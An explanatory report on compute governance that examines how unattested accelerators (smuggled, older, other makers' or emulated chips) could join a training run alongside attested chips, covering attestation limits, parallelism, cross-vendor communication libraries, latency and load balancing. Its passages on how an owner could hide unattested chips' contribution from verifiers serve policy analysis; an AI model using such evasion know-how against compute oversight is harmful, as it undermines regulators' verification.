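# Mixing attested and unattested AI chips in one training run

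## Attested chips, unattested chips and how a training run divides its work

Compute governance is the regulation of advanced AI through the chips that developers train it on. These chips are accelerators, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, built for the arithmetic of AI training. They are convenient to regulate because a few companies dominate their supply and because, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, hardware is a physical good that one party can withhold from another, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Some proposals would also have each chip prove cryptographically what it is and what software it runs. Secure hardware inside the chip signs this proof, called an attestation, and an outsider can check it. A governed chip is one that can attest and that also enforces the rules of a regulator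 or an international agreement.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 governed chips in a data centre that inspectors know about, and 3,000 accelerators that produce no attestations in a second building. Some of the 3,000 came through a middleman in breach of export controls, some are left over from an earlier generation, and the rest come from a maker that never joined the scheme. The company connects the buildings by cable and trains one model on all 13,000 chips. Every attestation from the governed chips is true. How much the extra 3,000 add to the run, and whether the governed chips could exclude them, depend on what the chips in a training run have to send one another, how often, and through which parts of the machine.

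### What an attestation covers

*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary for attestation. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values and issues a result, which a relying party uses to decide whether to trust the attester.

NVIDIA fuses keys into its H100 GPU at manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), and the chip checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then use a secret key to sign measurements of its own state, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device signed them. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a verifier learns the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements match the reference ones, and whether the report contains the random number the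 verifier sent, which rules out the replay of an old report. Other parts of the machine can attest too. Intel describes an arrangement that checks the server's CPU alongside the GPU, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers networking equipment.

Commercial customers use these features to protect their data in rented machines. A treaty would need attestation that resists a state with physical access to the chips. Ansari calls the gap between this and commercial attestation substantial but narrowing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*) think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

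Even if attestation worked perfectly, the problem in the two-building case would remain, because a signature covers only the device that made it. Birkholz and colleagues allow for composite devices, such as a router with several slots, in which every part produces its own evidence and a lead attester reports the layout of the whole. A training cluster has no such enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues note that a server's CPU can detect the devices and network ports of its own server but may have no information about the cluster's overall layout, and that a network switch has information only about its direct neighbours. They conclude that a verifier needs to know which devices took part in a run, since otherwise the owner can report selectively. If a rule caps the arithmetic that may go into one model, accurate readings from 10,000 attested chips will still give too low a total when unattested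 chips also contributed.

Baker and colleagues draw this distinction in their account of verification. They separate checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules from checking that no undeclared use exists. The second task, which covers the second building, includes searching for hidden data centres and for large scattered collections of chips.

### Four kinds of unattested chip

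Smuggled chips are technically the simplest case. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion of AI chips to countries under US export controls. A diverted chip may be the same model as the governed ones, with working attestation hardware. It then counts as unattested only because its owner never presents its signature to a verifier. It runs the same software at the same speed, so a cluster that combines such chips with governed ones has uniform hardware even though the chips differ in legal status.

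Older chips lack attestation hardware, or the owner has no way to use it. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, observe that many rented accelerators, especially consumer and workstation cards, give the tenant no way to get an attestation from the vendor. They instead use a program that recognises an individual GPU by small differences in how long its cores take to reach memory, and they ran it on parts as old as NVIDIA's V100. This method requires the host's cooperation, since a host can decline to run the program.

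Which chips count as "older" depends on the scheme. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a chip on sale today could lack the features a treaty requires but still be fast when the treaty takes effect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider adding a secure processor alongside existing chips. This could bring older chips into a scheme, but someone would have to locate them first.

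Chips from a maker outside the scheme may also be able to attest. Baker and colleagues report that Huawei, Graphcore and Google, as well as NVIDIA, have built or announced versions of the necessary features. To believe the result, however, the verifier needs reference values for the chip and a reason to trust those who designed and manufactured it. Rival states may not have that reason to trust each other's chipmakers.

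"Emulated" can mean two things that differ enormously in speed. One is translation software, which lets real accelerators from another maker run programs written for a governed chip. The arithmetic still happens on an accelerator, so the only loss is the translation overhead. The other is an imitation of the chip itself, in software on ordinary CPUs or in programmable logic (chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure). Engineers use such imitations to test designs, but the imitations are far too slow to matter as a source of training compute. Neither kind can attest as a governed chip, because neither holds a key from the governed chip's maker. Anyone who extracted a real key could forge the signature, which is why Scher and Thiergart treat protecting the key as the main security issue when chips attest to their location.

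### One training step

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights, step by step, until the model predicts text well. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows one training step through a model similar to GPT-2, with about 128 million weights in 12 layers. This model is far smaller than any a treaty would cover, but a training step follows the same sequence in both.

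In the forward pass, a chip runs a mini-batch of text through the model's layers in order. In the example, a mini-batch is 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer produces intermediate values, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model predicts every next token, and the training program measures the error. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for each weight, which is a measure of how the error would change if that weight changed. The chip usually repeats both passes on further mini-batches and adds up the gradients until the run has processed a full batch. A batch in the example is 524,288 tokens, or 16 mini-batches, while large runs use batches of roughly one to ten million tokens. An optimiser then uses the summed gradients to adjust the weights, and the next step starts from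 the new weights.

A run is synchronous if every chip must finish its share of the work with the old weights before any chip starts using the new ones. This requirement causes most of the trouble with mixing different kinds of chips, because a chip that takes twice as long to finish its share makes all the others wait. Engineers call such a chip a straggler.

A single accelerator could train the example model but could not hold a large one. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights fill 200 GB, and Avesani and colleagues put the total memory for training at four to ten times the size of the model. Developers therefore divide the work among chips in three main ways, which they usually combine. The table gives the traffic for the example model when eight chips share the work.

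| Way of dividing | What the chips send | Size | How often | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients, summed over all copies of the model | 256 MB | Once per weight update | Network between servers |
| Pipeline parallelism | Activations forward and their gradients back, between neighbouring stages | 50 MB each way | Once per mini-batch at each boundary | Network between servers, over a short path if possible |
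| Tensor parallelism | Partial results inside a layer, summed over the group | 50 MB | Four times per layer for each mini-batch | Fast links inside a server |

### Dividing by data, by layers and within layers

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. Each of the eight chips processes two mini-batches, and then the chips sum their gradients using an all-reduce. This is a collective operation, meaning a joint exchange among many chips, that sums a quantity over all participants and returns the sum to each.

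The chips can combine their gradients by passing them around a ring. They divide the gradients into eight chunks and pass these around, adding as they go, until each chip holds one finished chunk. The finished chunks then go around again until every chip has all of them. With *p* chips and *M* bytes of gradients, each chip sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* bytes, which is 448 MB here, compared with 1.8 GB if every chip sent its gradients to every other. The amount never exceeds 2*M*, so adding chips adds little to the traffic per chip. The number of rounds does grow, as 2(*p* − 1), and the slowest link in the ring limits the speed of the whole exchange. For small messages, where the delay of starting each round matters more than the volume, libraries often arrange the chips as a tree instead, which takes about 2 log₂ *p* rounds.

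Data parallelism is the natural way for an unattested chip to join a training run. The chip needs enough memory for a copy of the model, or for its part of one, and a way to add its gradients to the sum. The resulting sum doesn't show which chip contributed what.

Many developers use a variant that saves memory by giving each chip only a slice of the weights and having it fetch the rest when needed. ZeRO-3, the most thorough version, generates about one and a half times as much traffic as the plain method. Some of this traffic also moves to the start of the forward and backward passes, so a slow link delays the run at several points in a step.

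Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so eight chips could take 12 each. The first chip processes a mini-batch and sends its activations to the second, and so on through the last chip. Gradients later travel back through the same chips in reverse. If each chip had to wait for the whole mini-batch, most chips would be idle most of the time, so developers split it into smaller pieces that different chips can process at the same time. Splitting the mini-batch doesn't change the total amount of data sent between chips.

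Splitting a model's layers into stages suits a mix of different chips for two reasons. First, each stage communicates only with its neighbours, and they pass data along without any joint arithmetic. Second, the stages can be unequal. Avesani and colleagues give the end stages in their example fewer layers because those stages have extra work related to the vocabulary, and a developer could give a slow chip fewer layers in the same way. The drawback is that each stage has to wait for data from its neighbour, so a late transfer leaves it idle.

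Whether pipeline or data parallelism sends less data depends on the model. If one pipeline processed the whole example batch, each boundary would carry 1.6 GB per step, compared with 256 MB of gradients for data parallelism. But making the layers ten times wider multiplies the activations by ten and the weights, and so the gradients, by roughly a hundred. For a fixed batch, pipelines therefore compare better as models grow.

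Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer across a group of chips. Each chip computes part of every result, and the group must combine the parts before continuing. The usual scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 48 per mini-batch for 12 layers. In the example, the forward pass through one layer takes about 3 milliseconds. For communication to keep up with computation, each chip in a ring would have to send about 59 GB a second, but a 200-gigabit network card carries only 25 GB a second.

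Delay slows tensor parallelism, as does limited bandwidth, because the chips exchange data synchronously at every layer, as *TACO* (2026), a paper on compressing this traffic, explains. Developers therefore keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server where they can, which *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) attributes to the strict order in which the chips need one another's data. *CrossPipe* (2025), on training across several data centres, rules out tensor parallelism between sites. An owner with two sorts of chip will almost always keep each tensor-parallel group to one sort, so that only pipeline or data-parallel traffic passes between the two.

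### Where an unlike chip can join

A training server typically holds eight accelerators, joined by fast proprietary links such as NVIDIA's NVLink or AMD's Infinity Fabric. PCI Express (PCIe), a more general connection, links the accelerators to the rest of the server, including the host and the network interface card (NIC). The host is the ordinary CPU and memory that feed the accelerators, and it can read whatever they send out unencrypted. Large clusters have two networks behind their NICs. The backend network carries the exchanges of the training run itself, and the frontend network carries training data, saved copies of the model, monitoring and management traffic.

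Chip makers' own links are effectively closed to other makers' chips. PCIe is open in principle, so one server could hold cards from two makers, but large buyers rarely mix them this way. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a communication library from Peking University, reports that accelerators come as complete servers. The chips within a server are therefore alike, and different kinds of chips are connected only between servers.

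Attested and unattested chips connect mainly through the backend network. Wang and colleagues observe that makers with no common technology inside the server still use the same method of networking between servers, remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which NICs move data between the memories of different machines without the CPUs copying it. A rack of another maker's servers can connect to the same switches as the governed servers.

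Data can also leave through the host. O'Gara and colleagues raise this as a problem for the "fixed set", a proposed rule under which a chip communicates at full speed only with a pre-authorised group. The chip could send its data over PCIe to the CPU, which would relay it to chips outside the group, probably at reduced speed.

The second building could also be connected through the frontend network, which uses ordinary Ethernet and already carries large files in and out of the cluster for legitimate reasons. This network is usually too slow for an exchange at every training step, so the owner would run the second building as an island, a group of chips with fast links inside and a slow link to everything else. The two groups would combine their weights only after many steps of separate training.

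## Moving data between chips of different makers

A smuggled NVIDIA chip can exchange data with a governed NVIDIA chip through the software that governed chips already use with each other. So can an older NVIDIA chip, as long as the software still supports it. A chip from another maker cannot use this software, because each maker writes its communication software for its own hardware. Several research groups and companies have recently written software that lets chips from different makers exchange data. Their designs show how much information two chips need about each other to do this, and their measurements show how much speed is lost.

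### Why the makers' libraries do not work together

A training program relies on a framework, usually PyTorch, to move data. The framework calls a collective communication library to carry out operations such as the all-reduce. NVIDIA's library is NCCL, and AMD's is RCCL. *HetCCL* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that spans both. It comes from Seoul National University and Samsung and is unrelated to the Peking University library of the same name, so the two are best called HetCCL (Seoul) and HetCCL (Peking).

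AMD develops RCCL from a copy of NCCL's code and keeps importing NCCL's new features, but a single all-reduce cannot span the two libraries, for two reasons. First, programs on the host control NVIDIA GPUs through an interface called CUDA and AMD GPUs through one called HIP, and each compiled library contains calls to only one of them. Second, an all-reduce has to add numbers as well as move them, and the libraries do the adding with small programs, called kernels, that run on the GPU. Kernels compiled for one maker's GPUs cannot run on the other's.

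General-purpose software has not yet closed this gap. PyTorch's *torchcomms* announces a new communication layer intended to combine several makers' chips in a single training job. The layer's first release has one backend for NCCL and another for RCCL. According to Kim and colleagues, whoever builds the software must choose one, so it can run on an NVIDIA cluster or an AMD cluster but not across both. Red Hat's *PyTorch Distributed is changing and torchcomms is why* (2026) reports that the main parts of the design were in place by July 2026, but some of the routes into PyTorch were still incomplete.

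The engineering is difficult even when the interfaces are similar. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server with eight NVIDIA H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs. Training frequently hung, and it ran stably only after extensive debugging.

A regulator could not rely on this incompatibility to keep other makers' chips out of a run. It is a by-product of how the makers build their software, and the owner of a cluster decides which libraries to install. HetCCL (Seoul) replaces NCCL and RCCL without changes to the drivers, compilers or training program. The open-source project FlagOS publishes another such library, FlagCX, which works with 11 makers' communication libraries. Its compatibility table lists all of them except Huawei's HCCL as able to join an all-reduce with other makers' chips.

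### Through host memory

The simplest way to move activations from an AMD accelerator to an NVIDIA accelerator in another server is to copy them to the first server's host, send them over an ordinary network connection, and copy them from the second host to the NVIDIA accelerator. Every maker provides a way to copy data between its accelerator and the host, since training data has to get in and results have to get out.

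The AMD server first copies the block over PCIe from the accelerator's memory into host memory. Gloo, an open-source communication library that runs on CPUs, then hands the block to the operating system. The operating system divides it into packets using TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, and passes them to the NIC. In the other server, the NIC delivers the packets to host memory, where the operating system reassembles the block. That server then copies the block over PCIe into the NVIDIA accelerator.

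Copying data through host memory works with almost any pair of accelerators, but the data crosses PCIe twice in each server and uses CPU time and memory bandwidth. HetCCL (Peking) found that copies between accelerator and host took over 3.8 times as long as copies within the accelerator's own memory.

Gloo is also a weak example of the method. According to PyTorch, its main use is passing small amounts of CPU data between machines and running tests, so a comparison with Gloo measures Gloo's own overhead as well as the overhead of going through the host. A transfer through host memory also doesn't have to use TCP, because a NIC can read host memory by RDMA too. PyTorch lists support for InfiniBand, a type of cluster network that provides RDMA, among Gloo's newer features.

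Developers can reduce the slowdown by sending data through host memory only where they must. Hu and colleagues first used Gloo only for pipeline traffic between the two makers' GPUs, giving each GPU its own NIC for that traffic, and used NCCL and RCCL for everything else. This was considerably faster than using Gloo for everything, but much slower than their later version, which avoided host memory.

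### Directly from one accelerator to another

The faster path uses RDMA to move data between the two accelerators' memories. It works over InfiniBand or over suitably configured Ethernet. Kim and colleagues describe the sequence for an NVIDIA sender and an AMD receiver, and Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describe how the connection starts:

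1. Software on each server reserves a buffer in its accelerator's memory, using that maker's own interface.
2. It registers the buffer with the local NIC, which can from then on read and write that part of the accelerator's memory over PCIe.
3. The two servers exchange connection details. These include the queues through which each NIC takes its instructions, and the addresses and access keys of the registered buffers.
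4. The sending server queues a send instruction, and the receiving server queues a matching receive instruction.
5. The sender's NIC reads the data straight from the NVIDIA accelerator and transmits it. The receiver's NIC writes it straight into the AMD accelerator.
6. Each NIC reports that the transfer is complete.

The host CPUs set up and start the transfer, but the data never enters host memory. HetCCL (Peking) runs its transfer logic on the host, where it needs only basic functions that nearly every maker provides. NCCL and RCCL run much of theirs on the accelerator, which ties that logic to one maker's programming tools.

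Because registering memory takes time, HetCCL (Peking) registers a pool of buffers once, 64 MB for each connection by default, and divides it into 4 MB pieces. A long transfer goes through the pool piece by piece, and the accelerator copies the next piece into place while the NIC sends the current one. A placeholder in the accelerator's work queue keeps later calculations from starting before the data they need has arrived. Hu and colleagues divide the work between host and accelerator in the same way in their faster version.

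### What RDMA reveals about the peer

According to Kim and colleagues, RDMA between different makers' GPUs does not require changes to the drivers, contrary to a common misconception. They found that once each side has registered its memory with a NIC, the receiver handles the data the same way whichever maker's GPU sent it, and even if it came from host memory. The bytes need no conversion, because both makers store numbers in the same layout.

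Intel engineers confirmed the point on other hardware. In *Enabling Cross-Vendor GPU Direct RDMA in UCX for Heterogeneous Systems*, Ao, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended UCX, an open-source communication framework, to support two Intel accelerators, the Gaudi 3 and the Arc B580. They connected each to servers with NVIDIA A100s. All the new code was on the Intel side, and they did not need to modify the NVIDIA servers.

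RDMA therefore gives a governed chip no information about what kind of chip it is exchanging data with. The access keys in step 3 are different from the keys used in attestation. An RDMA access key is a number that permits the use of one buffer. It contains no signature from a chip maker, and any device that has the number can use it. Data appears in the governed chip's buffer in the same way whether it came from another governed chip, a smuggled one, a rival maker's accelerator or an ordinary server's memory.

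The software above RDMA collects information about the hardware. When a run starts in Hu and colleagues' system, every process sends a description of its GPU to all the others. HetCCL (Peking) sorts the accelerators by maker before it plans any transfer. But these descriptions are meant for routing traffic efficiently, and they come from software on hosts that the owner controls, so the owner could misdescribe a chip without defeating any cryptography. Authenticating a governed chip's peer would require a separate exchange.

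### An all-reduce across two makers

A pipeline transfer only requires sending a block of activations from one chip to another. Data parallelism also requires an all-reduce, which neither Nvidia's NCCL nor AMD's RCCL can run across both makers' chips. The usual solution is to have each library sum the gradients from its own maker's chips, then combine only the totals across makers.

Suppose a run uses eight governed chips and eight chips from another maker, and each chip holds the 256 MB of gradients from the earlier example model. Each group first sums its own gradients and divides the total among its chips, so that each holds a 32 MB slice. Each chip then exchanges slices with its counterpart in the other group and adds the two together. Finally, the chips in each group share their summed slices until every chip has all 256 MB.

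In this scheme, 256 MB crosses between the groups in each direction, and would still do so with 8,000 chips on each side. HetCCL (Peking) generalises the exchange to any number of groups. With *C* groups and *M* bytes of gradients, each group sends about 2(*C* − 1)/*C* × *M* bytes to the others, which is the formula for a ring all-reduce with groups in place of individual chips.

Adding the slices is harder than moving them, because some accelerator has to run a kernel that does the addition. HetCCL (Seoul) compiles its kernels separately for NVIDIA and AMD and loads the right set on each server. That approach suits makers with good programming tools. The Peking team also wanted to support makers that supply a working communication library but no convenient way to write new kernels. Adding on the CPU would have worked, but the data would have had to go back through host memory.

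One solution uses the addition that each maker's library can already do. Within each group, the chips closest to a NIC form a smaller group called the border communicator. Suppose chip 1 holds its group's total for slice 1, and chip 2 holds the total for slice 2. The other maker's total for slice 1 goes to chip 2, into the part of its buffer reserved for slice 1, which is empty at that point. The border chips then run their own library's ordinary reduce operation on slice 1, which adds the total on chip 2 to the total on chip 1 and leaves the correct sum on chip 1.

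The library handles gradients from another maker's chips as if chip 2 had computed them. Attesting that the governed chips run their maker's unmodified communication library would therefore not rule out a contribution from another maker's chips. The method needs at least two chips in a group, and HetCCL (Peking) falls back on the CPU when there is only one.

The extra steps slow the transfer. The Peking team paired NVIDIA A800 servers with servers from three unnamed makers, and also paired servers from two of the unnamed makers with each other. For an all-gather, in which chips collect one another's data without summing it, the mixed groups reached 85.7% to 97.8% of the bandwidth that the slower maker's library achieved alone. For an all-reduce, they reached at most 70.8%.

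A further test measured the slowdown from the method alone, without the effect of mixing hardware. It used four identical NVIDIA servers, with 32 GPUs in all, treated as two groups from different makers. The all-gather ran at 97.4% of NCCL's normal bandwidth and the all-reduce at 59.1%. Much of the loss in a mixed all-reduce therefore comes from the workaround for addition, and a maker with better programming tools could avoid it.

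HetCCL (Seoul), which uses its own kernels, came closer to the limit. Kim and colleagues connected two servers with four NVIDIA V100s each and two with four AMD Radeon Pro W7800s each over InfiniBand. With 1 GB of data, every mixed operation ran at about the speed of the slower maker's library, and bandwidth held steady up to all 16 GPUs. The cluster was small, and its cards were old or workstation-class, without fast links inside the servers. The team could test current data-centre chips from only one maker at a time, in a single server, where HetCCL matched NCCL and RCCL.

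The HetCCL (Seoul) paper also compares its library with MPI, the long-established communication standard for supercomputers. MPI can connect NVIDIA and AMD GPUs if the user compiles it separately for each. MPI had lower latency for small messages, while HetCCL (Seoul) had higher bandwidth for large ones. In the all-reduce, HetCCL (Seoul) was faster at most sizes, because MPI often moves the data to the CPU for the addition.

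Two of the other teams, Tang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, avoid the mixed all-reduce by giving each pipeline stage to chips of one maker, so only activations and their gradients cross between makers. Tang and colleagues think a fast all-reduce across many kinds of chip is extremely hard to develop because each kind has its own software and server layout. Hu and colleagues expect an all-reduce that hasn't been tuned to the hardware to add unpredictable overhead. RDMA already provides the simple transfers that a pipeline needs.

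### Latency and bandwidth

A transfer takes roughly *α* + *M*/*β*, where *α* is the latency (the delay before data starts to arrive), *M* is the message size and *β* is the bandwidth. Latency dominates for small messages and bandwidth for large ones. A bridge between different makers' chips can have good latency and poor bandwidth, or the reverse.

HetCCL (Peking) fits this formula to its measurements. Startup latency was 0.05 to 0.18 milliseconds for the makers' own libraries between their own chips, 0.10 to 0.40 milliseconds for HetCCL's direct transfers, and 1.73 milliseconds for Gloo. Where the two makers' hardware differed in bandwidth, direct transfers beat the slower maker's own library by 13% to 45%.

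HetCCL (Peking) reports a headline figure of 17 to 19 times Gloo's bandwidth, but in the simplest test, a transfer between an NVIDIA chip and another maker's chip, it achieved somewhat more than six times Gloo's bandwidth. Gloo used RDMA between the hosts in these tests, so the difference is not due to TCP.

Tang and colleagues compared direct RDMA with a path that went through host memory and used TCP. Latency with direct RDMA was 9.94 times lower on average, ranging from 1.79 to 16.0 times lower depending on message size. Because the two paths differed in both route and protocol, the comparison does not show how much of this gain a better host path would recover.

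Ao and colleagues tested the host path more fairly, because they used UCX for both routes. Their network cards could carry at most 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) a second.

| Pair of accelerators | Measurement | Through host memory | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudi 3 and A100 | Latency, messages up to 16 KB | 8–11 microseconds | 44–55 microseconds |
| Gaudi 3 and A100 | Highest bandwidth | 8.7–9.3 GB/s | 11.8 GB/s |
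| Arc B580 and A100 | Latency, messages up to 16 KB | about 100 microseconds | about 10 microseconds |
| Arc B580 and A100 | Highest bandwidth | about 4.0 GB/s | 7.4 GB/s |

With the Gaudi 3, the host path reached about three-quarters of the direct path's bandwidth and had lower latency for small messages. A rule that blocked direct transfers to unattested chips but allowed the host path might therefore reduce bandwidth by about a quarter, far less than the comparisons with Gloo suggest. The loss could be larger on faster networks. In Hu and colleagues' servers, each GPU has a network card with four times the bandwidth of Intel's. If copying through the host levelled off at around 9 GB a second there too, more than 80% of the card's capacity would go unused. Ao and colleagues' tests do not show whether it would.

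The layout of a server can matter as much as the choice of path. Some servers have several NICs, each close to certain accelerators and separated from others by additional PCIe switches. Tang and colleagues had eight chips in one server simultaneously send 64 MB messages to another maker's server. When each chip used its nearest NIC, throughput per chip rose from 5.51 to 9.56 GB a second for one pair of makers, and from 5.23 to 9.91 for another. An owner can get this gain without new hardware by changing the configuration.

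### Which kinds of parallelism suffer

A link between different makers' chips would slow tensor parallelism most. If the link added even 0.1 milliseconds to each of the 14 rounds of a ring all-reduce over eight chips, the all-reduce would take 1.4 milliseconds longer. In the example model, the two all-reduces in a layer's forward pass would add 2.8 milliseconds to about 3 milliseconds of calculation.

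Data parallelism makes one large exchange per weight update, so bandwidth matters far more than latency. Sending 256 MB at 25 GB a second takes about 10 milliseconds, so an extra 0.4 milliseconds of latency makes little difference. A large model has hundreds of times as much gradient data to send, so latency matters even less. Latency affects ZeRO-3 more, because its traffic is spread over the whole step.

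Pipeline parallelism falls in between, and whether latency or bandwidth limits it depends on the size of the model. In the small example model, the activations for one sequence take up about 1.6 MB. A 200-gigabit card sends that in 0.06 milliseconds, less than the latency of any cross-maker transfer the Peking team measured. The 100-billion-weight model that Tang and colleagues trained has much wider layers and longer sequences, so one sequence produces about 67 MB of activations. Sending that at 9.56 GB a second takes 7 milliseconds, so a latency of 0.4 milliseconds adds about 6%.

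A pipeline can also hide much of this time by computing on one piece of a batch while it sends another, so the large differences between transfer methods shrink in a full run. When Tang and colleagues replaced direct RDMA with TCP through the host in a run on 1,408 chips, each training step took only 10.1% longer.

Distance can add more latency than a change of maker. HetCCL (Peking) had 1.2 to 2.4 times the latency of the makers' own libraries. According to Red Hat, latency is about 7 times as high between racks as within one rack, about 15 times as high between zones of a data centre network, and about 30 times as high between data centres. An owner who keeps unattested chips in a second building would face the larger delay from distance even if those chips were all made by NVIDIA.

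## Sharing one model among chips of unequal speed

Suppose eight governed chips each process 4 training sequences a second, and their owner adds eight unattested chips that each process 2. Together, the 16 chips could process 48 sequences a second. The owner trains with data parallelism and splits each batch of 480 sequences evenly, giving every chip 30. The governed chips finish in 7.5 seconds and then wait, because the unattested chips need 15. The cluster therefore processes 32 sequences a second, the same as the governed chips alone. If the added chips were any slower, the cluster would process fewer sequences a second than it did without them.

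The owner can avoid this by giving the slower chips less work, either as a smaller share of the batch or as fewer layers of the model. Mixed-run efficiency measures how well this works. It is the throughput of the combined cluster divided by the sum of its parts' throughputs when they run separately. The even split above has an efficiency of 32/48, or 67%.

### Smaller batches for slower chips

If chip *i* processes *s_i* sequences a second and the whole batch contains *B* sequences, the chip's share should be

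*b_i* = *B* × *s_i* / Σ *s_j*

where the sum runs over all the chips. Every chip then needs *b_i*/*s_i* = *B*/Σ*s_j* seconds, which is the same for all of them. In the example, each governed chip gets 40 sequences and each unattested chip 20. They all finish in 10 seconds, and the cluster reaches 48 sequences a second, 1.5 times the throughput of the even split. The training program also has to weight the gradients so that every sequence counts equally, whichever chip processed it.

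Kim and colleagues tested this method with HetCCL (Seoul) in almost the same proportions, using eight NVIDIA V100s and eight AMD Radeon Pro W7800s. They set the shares from a trial run, which took 80 seconds for the largest model and less for the others. By specification, the V100 is only 1.24 times as fast as the W7800, at 112 against 90.5 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations a second). In training it was about twice as fast, which they attribute mainly to AMD's less mature software. Shares based on the specifications would therefore have given the AMD chips too much work.

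Mixed-run efficiency averaged about 90% and peaked at 97% on models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters (weights). The 16 GPUs trained up to 1.48 times as fast as the eight NVIDIA GPUs alone.

Compared with an even split, balancing the batches multiplied throughput by 1.22 for the smallest model and only 1.08 for the largest, against an ideal of 1.5. Larger models have more gradients to exchange, and dividing the batch differently doesn't shorten that exchange. The 90% figure compares the mixed system with two single-maker systems that were also limited by communication, since they exchanged gradients over the same kind of network. On a faster network, computation would take up more of each step, so balancing the work between chips would matter more.

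### Fewer layers for slower chips

In a pipeline, each piece of the batch, called a micro-batch, passes through every stage, so the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline. If a 48-layer model is split into two stages and one stage's chips are twice as fast as the other's, the fast stage should take 32 layers and the slow stage 16.

Layers are a coarse unit for dividing a model among chips of unequal speed. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, give the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, split into eight stages of five layers each. Moving one layer changes a stage's work by 20%.

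Memory causes more trouble than coarseness, because a stage with more layers has to store more weights, gradients and activations. According to Yu and colleagues, the computing power of accelerators has grown about 16-fold in five years and their memory less than fivefold. A fast chip therefore often lacks the memory for as many layers as its speed would justify. Yu and colleagues tested this on two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, one about 1.2 times as fast as the other but with the same memory. With existing methods of assigning layers, the slowest device took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest when training a 175-billion-parameter model, which left up to 32% of the computing power idle. When Yu and colleagues ignored the memory limits, the slowest device took between 1.09 and 1.13 times as long.

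Dividing a model badly between two kinds of chip can yield less throughput than either kind provides alone. In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) divided a 32-layer model between one maker's chips with 32 GB of memory and another's with 64 GB. A split based on measured speed would have given the 32 GB chips 21 layers, but that many did not fit. A split based on memory gave them 8 layers and the 64 GB chips 24. This version ran, but the 32 GB chips idled for about 59% of each cycle. Together the chips reached 55 teraflops, against 70 for the 32 GB chips alone and 86 for the 64 GB chips alone, a mixed-run efficiency of 35%. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because the estimate behind the 21-layer split has the 32 GB chips running 1.9 times as fast as the others, yet they were slower in the separate runs.

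Engineers can reduce how much memory a chip needs in several ways. With recomputation, a chip discards its activations after the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass, so repeating the forward pass adds about a third to the arithmetic. Meng and colleagues use recomputation only on chips that are short of memory. A chip can also move data it does not need immediately into host memory.

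Yu and colleagues instead build several complete pipelines and give the slower ones a smaller share of the batch. A batch can be split much more finely than a model. In the DeepSeek models they examined, the batch had at least 48 times as many sequences as the model had layers. As they increased the mismatch between memory and speed, the ratio between the slowest and fastest device stayed between 1.09 and 1.17, but it rose from 1.11 to 1.87 when devices held unequal numbers of layers.

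The drawback of separate pipelines is that they have to sum their gradients, because each holds its own copy of every layer. Yu and colleagues used one maker's chips throughout, so they could sum the gradients with that maker's library. If each pipeline ran on a different maker's chips, the owner would need the all-reduce across makers, which lost at least 29% of the slower maker's bandwidth in HetCCL (Peking).

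### Why makers usually meet at a pipeline stage

Most systems that combine chips from different makers keep each pipeline stage on one maker's chips, so no all-reduce has to run between makers. HetCCL (Seoul) is the exception and mixes makers' chips within data parallelism.

The stage boundary also lets each maker's chips run with their own settings. In H2, Tang and colleagues choose the tensor-parallel width, the number of layers and the use of recomputation separately for each kind of chip. They put the chips with the most memory at the front of the pipeline, because a front stage starts several micro-batches before the gradients of the first one return and must store the activations of all of them. The last stage can begin the backward pass on each micro-batch right after its forward pass, so it needs much less memory.

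### The time for one step

Tang and colleagues choose among the possible arrangements with a formula for the length of a training step. In slightly simplified notation, it is

*T* = max over stages *i* of [ *b* × *C_i* + *U_i* + *α* × Σ *C_j* ]

where the sum covers every stage except *i*. The planning program looks for the arrangement with the smallest *T* that fits in every chip's memory.

- *b* is the number of micro-batches that each pipeline processes in a step. With a fixed batch, running more pipelines side by side makes *b* smaller.
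- *C_i* is the time stage *i* needs to compute one micro-batch. It equals the number of layers in the stage multiplied by the time per layer for the forward pass, the backward pass and, if the stage uses it, recomputation.
- *U_i* is the time to update the stage's weights, including any part of the gradient exchange that the chips cannot carry out during the backward pass.
- *α* × Σ *C_j* is the idle time while the pipeline fills at the start of a step and empties at the end, which engineers call the bubble. *α* is 1 for the common schedule that Tang and colleagues use and 0 for schedules that eliminate the bubble.
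- The maximum appears because the step ends only when the slowest stage has finished.

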